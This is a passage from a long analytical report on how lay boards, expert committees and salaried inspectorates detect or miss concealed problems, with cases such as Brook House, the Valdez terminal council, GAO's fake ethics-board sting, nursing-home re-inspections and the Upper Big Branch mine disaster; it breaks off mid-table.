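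The rule does protect against false accusations. Suppose that each of five independent sources has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a real problem and a 5 per cent chance of suggesting one that does not exist. The table shows what inspectors would report under two rules.

| Situation | Report if any one source shows it | Report only if three sources show it |
|---|---|---|
| No problem exists | 23% (false alarm) | 0.1% (false alarm) |
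| A real problem that nobody hides | 92% | 32% |
| A real problem that staff keep out of the three institutional sources | 64% | 0% |

Requiring three sources nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more real problems, especially concealed ones. The figures are invented, but the zero detection rate for concealed problems doesn't depend on them. Staff control three of the five sources, so only two could reveal a problem that staff conceal.

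Singh Bhui told the Brook House Inquiry that inspectors could still mention single pieces of evidence and that the rule kept their findings rigorous. Inspectors had reason to be careful, because the Home Office checks each draft for factual errors. In 2016 one inspector thought the Home Office had suggested a change to protect its decisions from legal challenge. But Eves found that inspectors had sometimes given single sources too little weight.

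Inspectors also applied the rule unevenly, passing on an uncorroborated reassurance from staff while their conclusion gave little weight to uncorroborated allegations from detainees. Their 2019 report said, based on what staff had told them, that no staff had seen unjustified force and that all of them would report inappropriate behaviour. It also found no evidence of an abusive culture and said that nobody had alleged an assault in confidential interviews. Eves thought this was somewhat misleading, because at least four detainees had reported assaults by staff in the survey.

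Singh Bhui also said that inspectors were considering an alternative, in which they would report what detainees say and then explain whether other evidence supports it. Eves thought this would be a huge improvement. Inspectors would keep a high standard for their own conclusions without hiding the allegations from readers, who could then ask for an investigation.

### How far one case can be generalised

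Brook House shows that abuse can go unexposed despite full legal access, frequent visits and an unannounced professional inspection. Like records of detected fraud, the case cannot show how often this happens, because hidden abuse leaves no record.

It is also poor evidence about whether boards or inspectorates detect more problems, because only the board was present during the five months. The two bodies' judgements were not fully independent either, since the board tried to persuade the inspectors that Brook House deserved better ratings.

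The warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Other centres had similar proportions of detainees who felt unsafe, and at least four detainees at Brook House again alleged assaults in 2019, but no comparable scandal came to light in either case. Four allegations alone are not enough to show whether a centre has a culture of abuse, though they were a good reason to investigate further.

A lay board can be bolder than the Brook House board was in 2017. In October 2020, under new leadership, the same board wrote to the immigration minister about a programme of removal flights to Europe. Self-harm had risen markedly, and the board said that the effect on detainees amounted to "inhumane treatment". It was still made up of volunteers with essentially the same powers as in 2017, so its earlier timidity was not an unavoidable result of the design. Better leadership had improved what the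 board reported, but could not make the minister act on it. The Home Office took nearly eight weeks to reply, and its reply arrived on the day that a board member was due to give evidence to a parliamentary committee. Eves agreed that the timing looked like a cynical attempt to head off criticism.

### Reforms since the broadcast

Soon after the programme, the inspectorate extended inspections of removal centres to three weeks and asked charities to encourage detainees to speak to inspectors. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Statement on publication of the final report of the Brook House Inquiry* (2023) says that since 2017 it has offered every detainee a private interview, with an interpreter where needed, and sent all staff a confidential survey. In October 2017 inspectors noted "considerable unease" in the Home Office about the new approach, which Singh Bhui attributed to a fear that they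 would find more. A review in 2020 concluded that the extra scrutiny was worth the higher cost. But inspectors were already using the new methods in 2019, and Eves found the report of that year's inspection somewhat misleading about assaults. The extra evidence helps less if inspectors do not give it enough weight in their conclusions.

In 2020 the board adopted a new form for its weekly visits, organised under headings such as safety, and health and wellbeing, instead of as a tour of the building. Mary Molyneux, who chaired the board after the scandal, told the inquiry that members now considered in more detail why detainees behaved as they did.

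The two bodies have also helped each other. In May 2018 a new employee told the inspectorate that Brook House was short-staffed and "out of control". The inspectorate does little monitoring between inspections, so it passed the tip to the board, which raised it with the Home Office and G4S.

Neither body can enforce its advice. At each inspection of Brook House, inspectors found that the centre had achieved fewer than half of their previous recommendations. In 2022, it had fully achieved only one of the 12 main recommendations from 2019. The inquiry addressed the same weakness in monitoring boards in its Recommendation 32. It asked the government to publish a response to every concern a board raises about a removal centre, to update the rules on the boards' role, and to consider giving the boards' national leadership a legal basis.

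The Home Office's *Government Response to the Public Inquiry into Brook House Immigration Removal Centre* (2024) accepted "the broad thrust" of the inquiry's recommendations. Its only promise on the boards was to legislate for their status when parliamentary time allowed. It did not commit to publishing replies to their concerns or mention updating the rules on their role. It also attributed the filmed abuse to "a small number" of staff, an explanation close to the one Eves had rejected. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that she called the response "inadequate" and asked for a "reset".

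### What the two bodies have found recently

Inspectors returned in August 2024 and found that conditions had worsened sharply. Since 2022, assaults on staff had risen from 14 to 80 and fights from eight to 50, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Health services at ‘breaking point’ as self-harm rises at immigration centre*. Self-harm had more than doubled. Inspectors followed up 13 concerns in July 2025, and HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an independent review of progress at Brook House* (2025) judged progress good on five, reasonable on five and insufficient on two, and found no progress on one.

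The lay board's report on 2025 covers some of the same subjects. It discusses Brook House and Tinsley House together because one board now monitors both.

| Subject | Inspectorate: three-day review, July 2025 | Lay board: reports on all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffs on hospital visits | 95% of detainees | 97% of detainees, both centres |
| Rule 35 reports on suicide risk at Brook House | Three in six months, while staff put 28 detainees on constant watch | 12 assessments in the year |
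| Officers' conduct | Detainees very positive about how staff treated them | Inconsistent, with at least one alleged unprovoked assault by an officer |
| Healthcare staff | Morale and culture much improved | So many complaints that poor conduct appeared systemic |

The board and the inspectorate agree closely on handcuffing, which the centre records, and both found too few reports on suicide risk. They differ on how staff behave, perhaps partly because of timing. The inspectors gave at least three months' notice and visited for three days, when the centre held only 192 men. The board also saw the following months, when a new scheme to return people to France brought in many vulnerable detainees and put pressure on the health service.

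The board's account also includes incidents that a short visit could easily miss. In one, an officer used force on a man who had stepped towards an assistant director of Serco. The paperwork contained three different interpretations of that step, and the same assistant director then reviewed whether the force was justified. The Home Office representative did not object. A board member needed no technical training to notice this conflict of interest, but did need to be present and to read the paperwork afterwards. The board also reported that a member of healthcare staff had said a man who harmed himself was "faking it for attention". Inspectors had left a very similar allegation out of their report nine years earlier.

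By 2026 the two bodies were giving different overall impressions. In its annual report, the inspectorate called the treatment of immigration detainees "generally decent" and noted improvement at Brook House, according to EIN, an immigration information service. The board, in a report published that September, described the Gatwick centres as relatively volatile. It counted 557 uses of force in 2025, 517 of them at Brook House. The total was down from 785 in 2024, when the average population was about 10% higher.

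The board also had less contact with the people it needed to question. It recorded 65 visits to Brook House in 2025, compared with 205 in 2017, although the two counts may not include the same things. The healthcare provider took nearly three months to supply data, which delayed the board's report. Early in 2025 the Home Office team that deals with detainees' immigration cases told members they were no longer welcome to drop in and should email their questions. Members found the replies slower and follow-up questions harder to ask.

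## What do standing boards find, and what do they miss?

The lay board at Brook House missed serious abuse, but a single board is a poor guide to boards in general. Researchers and auditors have examined several others, from volunteers who visit police cells to a committee of nuclear specialists, and at least one of these boards exposed a hidden problem.

### Volunteers in police stations

Custody visitors are volunteers who check how the police in England and Wales treat people in their cells. They are lay overseers, like the Brook House board and the volunteer ombudsmen who visit nursing homes in the United States. In 1979–80, amid concern about deaths in custody, the MP Michael Meacher proposed that members of the public visit police stations at random and without warning. Lord Scarman took up the proposal in his report on the Brixton riots of 1981. The government set up an informal scheme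 five years later, and a statutory one replaced it in 2002.

*Custody visiting* (Kendall, 2020) describes how one local scheme worked between January 2014 and March 2016. Kendall interviewed 23 visitors, 17 detainees, 24 police and civilian custody staff and several lawyers and officials, and he accompanied visitors on 21 visits. Before he began, he worked out what a good visitor should do, because recording only what visitors did, such as entering cell blocks, talking to detainees and writing reports, would not have shown him what they did not do.

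The visits were predictable. One visitor told Kendall that the whole point was to turn up unannounced, but also described visiting on the same evening each month. In the inspection game, an overseer who inspects on a known date deters nobody on the other days. Officers could also keep visitors waiting at the door, which gives staff time to tidy up. One sergeant kept two visitors waiting so long that one of them called it the worst treatment he had received in 17 years, but the visitors left it out of their report.

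Visitors talked to detainees within earshot of custody staff. One detainee wanted to complain that staff had ignored questions for two hours, but could not because the staff were standing there. Visitors never asked why a detainee had gone to hospital or why someone was not receiving legal advice. They rarely checked that staff were carrying the knives needed to cut down someone trying to hang themselves. The scheme's administrator had advised new recruits not to challenge the police but to report concerns to him.

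Kendall thought the visitors did not see themselves as independent regulators. One visitor felt most effective when the police accepted visitors "as part of a team". Another hoped to persuade detainees to give up crime. Visitors tended to assume that anyone in a cell had done something wrong, and only one expressed concern that visitors were too close to the police.

The visitors' reports had little effect. A typical one used 24 words to describe a visit that had probably lasted half an hour. The administrator told visitors that the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the local force, used their reports to hold the police to account, but he told Kendall that this had never happened. Visitors were not free to publish their own views. After an inquest jury found the police partly responsible for a death at a station that one group visited, the group did not discuss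 the inquest at its next meeting.

Kendall attributes all this to the power of the police on their own territory. Visitors depend on officers for entry, information and safety, and gradually adopt the officers' view of what is normal. They are captured without any bargain or bribe, as happened at Brook House.

Other academics have objected that one scheme cannot represent the whole country. Kendall replies that he studied eight quite different sites, had worked as a visitor in another area for three years, and examined the national bodies that shape every local scheme, though he agrees that someone should test his conclusions elsewhere. He had no independent record of what went wrong in these cells, so he could not measure what share of problems the visitors missed, but he shows that they did not do the things that would have helped them find problems. The fieldwork is a decade old, but Kendall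 (2025) maintains that the scheme is still designed to cause the police as little trouble as possible.

Even so, the visitors are the only outsiders who routinely see detainees in their cells. According to the University of Birmingham, each custody suite had a full inspection only once every six years. Abolishing the visits without replacing them would leave long periods with no outside scrutiny.

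### A citizens' council that hires engineers

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The following year Congress provided for a local council to monitor the tankers and the terminal at Valdez where they load. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council has 19 member organisations, including towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native groups that the spill affected. It has a lay board of local citizens, but it also has an executive director and staff, and it commissions work from specialists.

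The council gets nearly all its money from the company it watches, Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the terminal and the pipeline for three oil companies. In the council's *Budget Status Report* (2025), Alyeska accounts for $4.37 million of the $4.45 million in expected revenue, or 98 per cent. The council says the contract that supplies this money also guarantees the council's independence. Alyeska also reimburses two official overseers, the federal Bureau of Land Management and its Alaskan counterpart, for the cost of their oversight, according to GAO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025).

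The council can pay for studies, so its members don't have to recognise every sign themselves. In 2017 it published a study that questioned the design of new tugs for escorting tankers (Alaska Public Media, *Report pinpoints concerns over new oil tanker escorts for Prince William Sound*, 2017). The council's *Terminal operations* lists other commissioned work, such as a review of how Alyeska had inspected two of its tanks. Another consultant, Sahu, examined what happened after snow clearance damaged tank vents in 2022 (*Alyeska Valdez Marine Terminal Volatile Organic Compound (VOC) Emissions*, 2025). Alyeska had tried to limit the escape of vapours by managing the pressure in the tanks, but Sahu concluded that this had not worked and that substantial emissions had occurred.

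The damaged vents led to the council's best-documented discovery. GAO says 12 of the terminal's 14 crude oil tanks leaked vapour. Current and former Alyeska employees brought safety concerns to the council, and in June 2022 it began an assessment by Billie Pirner Garde, a consultant on corporate safety culture. Garde knew the industry and had long practice in getting employees to talk, because she had worked with Alyeska for about a dozen years from the mid-1990s and had later investigated hundreds of employees' concerns at BP, then one of the pipeline's owners.

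In her 180-page report, which the council published in April 2023, Garde concluded that the terminal posed an "unacceptable safety risk". Anchorage Daily News' *Report says safety culture at Valdez Marine Terminal presents unacceptable risk* (2023) lists some of her examples: disarmed safety alarms, emergency exits that did not work properly, and fuel-truck drivers without the right safety training. Some employees told her that they had suffered retaliation for raising concerns, and others said that raising them was futile. According to the council's *Council report assesses risks and safety culture at Alyeska's Valdez Marine Terminal*, Alyeska already had all the substantive safety information she reported. The council learned of the dangers because some insiders trusted it enough to talk.

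Alyeska disputed a number of Garde's conclusions. It said that in a 2022 survey more than 94 per cent of workers said they were committed to an open work environment. But a worker can be committed to openness and still be afraid to speak up. Alyeska's accident record is a better argument. GAO counted two accidents along the pipeline between 2015 and 2025 that affected people or the environment, a better rate than half of the other large operators of hazardous liquid pipelines had. However, this record mostly concerns the pipeline, and ten years is too short to show much about the chance of a rare disaster at the terminal. Alaska's occupational safety officials had also already raised concerns of their own that supported some of Garde's findings.

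The council then asked Congress for an audit of the official oversight of the terminal, and KNBA (2025) reports that Alaska's two senators requested one in response. GAO found that the agencies overseeing the pipeline had scaled back their joint work, closing their shared office and publishing no joint report since 2007. In 2018 the Bureau of Land Management cut its staff in Valdez from three to one and moved the remaining person from technical oversight to permits. After a fire during tank cleaning in August 2023, the council asked the agencies who was responsible for overseeing such work. Three replied that no single agency had authority over all of it.

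GAO examined the agencies rather than the terminal, so it did not confirm Garde's verdict on Alyeska. Alyeska has nevertheless hired outside auditors, trained its supervisors and reassessed its maintenance backlog, according to the council's *Two years later*. Employees were still bringing safety concerns to the council and to Garde.

### The medical device that did not exist

Expert boards should be better at recognising danger, and GAO tested some of them with a fake research proposal. In the United States, an institutional review board, or ethics board, must approve many kinds of research on people before it begins. Federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including one scientist and one non-scientist, and enough professional competence to judge the research. Some boards belong to universities, and others are independent businesses.

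*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reported to Congress the results of GAO's test of three independent ethics boards. Investigators invented a company, whose only premises were a mailbox, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the regulator's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators forged a CV and a medical licence for a fictitious researcher and sent the proposal to the three boards.

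One board unanimously approved the proposal after asking for small changes, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The board's minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check the FDA's online database. The proposal also mentioned animal tests, but the board never asked for the results.

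The other two boards turned it down, and a member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". One board asked for the animal results, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. GAO's team could not answer their questions and withdrew.

The difference between the boards shows that competent reviewers can detect a dangerous study from its paperwork. But none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence. The two that refused did so because the study looked unsafe, not because they realised it was fake. Suppose a board recognises 90 per cent of the dangers that applicants disclose and none that they conceal. Better experts might raise the 90 per cent to 99, but the board would still miss every concealed danger.

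The boards dealt with the fake company only by email or fax. Kutz noted that a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed the investigators' lack of expertise, and a visit would also have shown that the company had no facility. Dueber, speaking for Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, told BioWorld that ethics boards did not have to check applicants' credentials. Coast changed its policy afterwards. It later announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

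This weakness can affect patients. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no licence to practise medicine in the United States. The ethics board had failed to make sure participants knew the risks, and the FDA found that the board had not adequately supervised the trial.

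GAO's test cannot show how often ethics boards approve bad research. GAO chose boards that required relatively little initial paperwork, and these may also have been less careful than average. Even if it had chosen boards at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). A real company could have started testing with the one approval, despite the two refusals. If each board independently had a one-in-three chance of approving a dangerous study, a company that approached three would get at least one approval about 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³).

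### Would another committee decide the same way?

Two expert boards should usually reach the same decision on the same application. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested this with 150 animal research proposals, each reviewed by two committees from American research institutions. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a proposal, the other usually approved it.

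The committees may still have agreed about most proposals. If every committee approved 90 per cent of proposals by drawing lots, two committees would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A high rate of agreement would therefore be poor evidence of skill. It is more telling that one committee's refusal did not help to predict the other's.

The study measured consistency, not accuracy, and a committee may have had good reasons that its counterpart could not know, for instance if the first committee was familiar with the laboratory. But if two committees' decisions on the same papers are unrelated, at most one committee's decisions can closely reflect the quality of the proposals. Reviewers also judged 61 per cent of the proposals hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing in justifying the type and number of animals. When readers cannot follow an application, a researcher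 can easily leave out a problem, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

### Three specialists at a nuclear plant

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee monitors a nuclear power plant in California that Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) owns and runs. The state's utilities regulator created the committee in 1988 as part of a settlement over the plant's electricity prices.

The committee has three members, who serve staggered three-year terms. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state energy commission each appoint one. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5460* (2026) explains that candidates must have experience of nuclear power and nuclear safety. The rules limit candidates' investments in PG&E and the income and gifts they receive from it. They also exclude anyone who has supported or opposed the company as a witness or intervenor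 in the plant's licensing proceedings. This exclusion protects the committee's neutrality, but it also rules out some of the people most likely to know the plant's weaknesses.

Members receive a retainer of $10,800 a year, which covers their first 40 hours of work outside meetings at $270 an hour. They earn the same rate for meetings and any further work. Electricity customers provide most of the committee's budget. In 2024–25 the money came mainly from PG&E's revenues, and the company charged it to its own customers, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. By 2026–27 most of it came from a charge on the customers of many suppliers. PG&E therefore has less financial control over the committee than Alyeska appears to have over the Alaskan council, though the council has published severe criticism.

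The California Public Utilities Code gives the committee the right to examine the plant each year and to make additional visits. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes one set of visits that one member and two consultants made over three days in March 2023. They met the site's vice president, reviewed the critique of an emergency exercise and examined long-range plans for equipment. They also met the senior resident inspector of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which has its own inspectors at the plant.

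It is hard to establish whether the committee has ever found a hidden hazard before federal inspectors did. It meets managers and those inspectors on its visits, so the NRC probably already knows some of what it learns. Its clearer contribution is to offer a second expert opinion in public, through annual reports with recommendations and open meetings near the plant. The NRC scheduled a ten-minute presentation of its own safety assessment at one of these meetings in June, with staff available afterwards to answer the public's questions (NRC, 2026).

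Committee members can also serve for many years. One member, Per Peterson, joined in 2004 and was completing his seventh term in June 2026. Someone who has followed a plant for 22 years may notice a slow decline that a newcomer would miss, but that familiarity could also make them less critical. Peterson also works part-time for another nuclear company, although the utilities commission found no conflict of interest.

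### What a board needs in order to find things

The Alaskan council probably uncovered more than the custody visitors because employees could reach it without going through their managers, whereas detainees had to speak in front of custody staff. Members' expertise does not explain the difference, since both are lay bodies. The ethics boards had more expertise than the visitors but saw only what applicants chose to send them. In each case, what the board learned depended heavily on whether the organisation controlled the board's sources of information.

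Independent information is of limited use to a board that cannot assess it. The council solved this by hiring Garde and engineers. A custody visitor who heard something worrying had no specialist to ask, only an administrator who worked for the commissioner. Publication also matters, because if Alyeska had been able to keep Garde's report private, employees would have had less reason to bring their next concern to the council.

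Outside company directors face a similar difficulty, because learning what managers know takes time and the managers' cooperation. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive can leave a strict board poorly informed by volunteering less information. Adding outsiders does not solve this unless they have an easy way to check what managers tell them. The ethics board that approved the fake device could have found reasons for doubt by searching a public database.

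These cases cannot show which feature matters most, because the council has money, specialists, access to insiders and freedom to publish, while the custody visitors had almost none of these. The council might have done nearly as well with only two of them. A successful disclosure also does not show how many other problems the council has missed. Still, its record is strong evidence that a board can speak out even when the company it oversees funds it. A contract and a law protect the council, and its members represent communities that would suffer from another spill.

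### The case for boards that discover little

Judging boards only by what they uncover may be unfair, because governments also create them to keep attention on known problems and to let affected people take part. For example, before 1998, loading tankers at Valdez released large amounts of vapour, including benzene, which causes cancer. The Alaskan council reports in *Terminal Operations* that its work helped it press for vapour-capture equipment, which Alyeska finished installing that year. The problem was already known, so the council had to keep asking for a remedy, which is the last of the five steps of detection.

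A standing board can also remain active after official overseers become less committed. In the 1990s, the agencies that oversaw the pipeline and the terminal shared an office in Anchorage, published monitoring reports and ran a hotline for worried employees. As the agencies withdrew from much of this joint work, the council remained and drew Congress's attention to the change.

A board's effect on legitimacy is harder to judge. People who live near a nuclear plant may reasonably want to question someone who works for neither the owner nor the regulator, even if that person finds nothing new. Custody visiting gave members of the public a way into police stations after the Brixton riots. But not all the detainees Kendall interviewed found the visits reassuring. One called them "pretty pointless" because the visitors could not change anything.

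A board that looks independent but checks little can also mislead other overseers. The US health department approved GAO's fake company for a list of institutions that had promised to follow the rules on human research, and in doing so accepted an ethics board that GAO had also invented. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day, and the department did not check whether the information in them was true. People at one of the ethics boards that rejected the device told GAO that the company had seemed more credible because it had an approval number.

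## What do salaried inspectorates find, and what do they miss?

Inspectors usually have more training than lay visitors, and they can check on site what an ethics board sees only on paper. Their visits might make organisations behave better, reveal what managers have hidden, or both, but each effect needs its own evidence. A factory owner may repair a machine because an inspector is coming, even if the inspector would never have noticed the fault. An inspector may also find many faults and still miss a fatal one.

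### Fewer injuries after an inspection

Comparing inspected workplaces with others would be misleading, because inspectors often go where accidents have recently happened, and a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one whether or not anyone inspects. California avoids this problem by inspecting some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one.

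Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and 8 to 51 per cent for costs. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

The US Department of Labor later reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they built their own comparison group by matching each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible. But the figures come from workers' compensation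 claims, so they understate the fall in injuries if inspections made workers more willing to claim, and overstate it if managers responded by discouraging claims.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported a similar result for a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. It estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. This implies that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that period.

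Neither result shows that inspectors found anything hidden. Managers may have fixed hazards that everyone on the shop floor already knew about, or taken more care because they thought an inspector might return.

### Loans that banks had called sound

Banks provide better evidence on concealment, because a bank has an obvious motive to hide bad loans. It has to recognise a likely loss once it classifies a loan as non-performing, meaning that the borrower has stopped paying or probably will not repay in full. It can delay recognising the loss through what economists call evergreening, which is lending the struggling borrower more money, some of which comes back as payments on the old debt.

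Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied unexpected on-site inspections of Italian banks. The choice of banks was close to random, so they could compare inspected banks with uninspected ones. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing. An early summary of the research, *The Real Effect of Banking Supervision* (2019), reports that inspected banks also wrote off more of the value of loans already in trouble. A general downturn would have affected uninspected banks too, so Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks tend to under-report losses unless someone checks them.

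A nervous bank might also downgrade borderline loans. The banks' later lending fits the concealment explanation somewhat better. They lent less to ailing firms and more to productive or new ones, and the productive firms hired and invested more. However, a nervous bank would probably also drop its weakest borrowers first.

Inspectors may not have to visit an organisation that must send them detailed records. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found that when software at Brazil's central bank prompted supervisors to act, the banks concerned revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weaker firms.

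Lending suits this kind of check because loans leave records that an outsider can compare. When an officer hits a detainee in a cell, the only record may be the officer's own. The banking results are therefore strong evidence that inspections can expose concealed problems, but weaker evidence that they will do so where the only traces are people's memories.

### Checking the inspectors

Measuring what inspectors miss requires someone to repeat their work, as the US government does for nursing homes. State inspectors must visit each home at least once every 15 months on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the standards. Their teams generally include nurses, social workers or dieticians. Federal inspectors then revisit some of the homes and compare their results with the state team's.

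GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 976 of these repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In 142 of them, about 15 per cent, the state's team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed a resident or put someone at immediate risk of death or serious injury. In about 70 per cent, the team had missed at least one less serious deficiency with the potential for more than minimal harm. The most commonly missed deficiencies were in basic care, such as preventing pressure sores and making sure residents ate and drank enough.

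The federal inspectors counted a problem as missed only if the state's team should have cited it on the evidence then available, since it might have arisen after the state's visit. CMS asked them to inspect the home 10 to 30 working days after that visit, with a team of the same size, and to include at least half of the residents whose care the state had examined. In one case they found that a home had not carried out monthly drug reviews since June 2006. The state's inspectors had not cited this failure, although the evidence was there when they visited.

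The 15 per cent figure is a share of all the repeat inspections, including those of homes with no serious deficiency, and not the share of serious problems that inspectors miss. State inspectors cited about one in five homes for a serious deficiency in fiscal 2007. If they cited the same share of the re-inspected homes, and none of these was among the 15 per cent with a missed deficiency, then 35 per cent of the re-inspected homes had a serious deficiency. Inspectors would have missed at least one in 43 per cent of those homes (15 ÷ 35). Any overlap between the two groups would make the figure higher.

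This is only a rough guide, because federal officials did not choose the homes at random. They could consider a state team's past performance or the number of residents with pressure sores, which may have raised the rate of misses. But federal inspectors can also overlook problems. A problem that a home hid from both teams would not count as a miss, so the figures mostly cover problems that a competent visitor could have seen.

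Federal inspectors found no missed serious deficiencies in seven states, but in nine others they found them in at least a quarter of repeat inspections. Some of this variation is probably luck, since several states had only about a dozen repeat inspections. If a state misses serious deficiencies in 15 per cent of its inspections, there is a 14 per cent chance that 12 repeat inspections will find no misses (0.85¹²).

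Federal inspectors also accompanied state teams on 4,023 visits and rated their work. They rated 7.7 per cent of teams below satisfactory for investigation and 9.2 per cent for deciding what the evidence showed. But people take more care when someone is watching. In South Dakota the observers rated no team below satisfactory on either skill, yet repeat inspections found that state teams had missed serious deficiencies in four of 12 homes. The sample is small, but it suggests that repeating an inspector's work is a better test than watching it.

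Inspectors can also find a problem and understate it. In 2003 GAO reviewed 76 state inspections of homes with a history of harming residents. In 39 per cent, the inspectors had documented harm but classified it as something less serious. A home whose problem is understated may avoid a fine and a return visit to check that it has fixed the problem.

A later GAO report showed modest improvement. The rate of misses for serious deficiencies fell from 16.5 per cent in fiscal 2007 to 14.1 per cent in 2008, while the rate for lesser ones rose from 73.5 to 74.8 per cent. The figures for serious deficiencies may not be directly comparable with the 15 per cent, because the 2008 report put the fiscal 2007 rate at 15.3 per cent, not 16.5. The later report may also have counted deficiencies that inspectors noticed but rated too low.

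The Association of Health Care Journalists' *GAO looks into why nursing home evals are flawed* summarises the causes that GAO identified in 2009, including poor methods, staff shortages, inexperienced inspectors and pressure from outsiders such as the nursing-home industry. More training would address only some of these.

### Where to send inspectors

If inspectors miss things, a government might try sending them more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that supports such trials. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

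The change improved the usual measures of activity. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they complied with the standards only slightly more.

The inspection game helps to explain why, because more frequent inspections deter little if the penalty is small. Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated penalties from records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, and found that they fell largely on extreme polluters. Ordinary polluters therefore faced an expected penalty close to zero, even when their chance of inspection doubled.

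When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Simulations by Duflo and colleagues suggest that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little to reduce pollution.

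This is compatible with the American studies, in which random inspections reduced injuries, because California drew its sample from dangerous industries, where even randomly chosen workplaces had injuries to prevent. Johnson and colleagues still estimated that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most, and nearly that many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries.

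However, inspectors need good information to use their discretion well. The Gujarat regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, warned that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules and misses dangerous firms that under-report their injuries. Making some visits at random can help an inspectorate find organisations that look safe only because they hide their problems well.

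### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a federal inspectorate, was responsible for inspecting it. In its investigation of the explosion, MSHA interviewed 269 people and found that the company had systematically concealed hazards.

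US law forbids mine staff to warn colleagues that inspectors have arrived. At Upper Big Branch, security guards radioed the mine office when inspectors came, according to Power Magazine, and miners testified that people on the surface routinely passed warnings underground. The warnings gave miners underground time to fix or hide hazards before the inspectors reached them. The company also changed the airflow in areas where inspectors planned to go. A court later convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings.

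Managers also kept two sets of records. Mines must list every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. At Upper Big Branch, the company recorded some hazards only in separate production and maintenance books. Keeping a second set of books is legal, according to an MSHA official's briefing reported in the magazine Safety+Health, but leaving hazards out of the official book is not. The company also reported only half of its accidents in 2009.

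The company discouraged tips too. MSHA's anonymous hotline received no complaints about underground conditions at the mine for about four years before the explosion. Miners told investigators that managers had threatened their jobs. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the subsidiary's president threaten to "get rid of every one of you".

Inspectors still found a great deal. In an internal review, MSHA (2012) counted 684 violations that inspectors had cited in the 18 months before the explosion. The proposed penalties came to just over $1.3 million, or about $1,900 per violation, which is probably little compared with the value of keeping the mine producing. MSHA had stronger powers but did not use them fully. District staff failed to refer eight violations to headquarters for possible treatment as "flagrant", the most serious category. They also did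 not open six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules, because they lacked the resources. A computer error kept the mine off a list for possible action over a pattern of violations.

The Independent Assessment Panel, a separate group of four experts, then reviewed the internal review at the request of the Secretary of Labor. Its report, *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), divides the disaster into three events and examines whether better enforcement could have prevented each one.

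| Event | What the company had done | Could inspectors have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cutting machine ignited methane | Ran the machine with worn cutting bits and missing water sprays | No, because bits and sprays can deteriorate quickly between visits |
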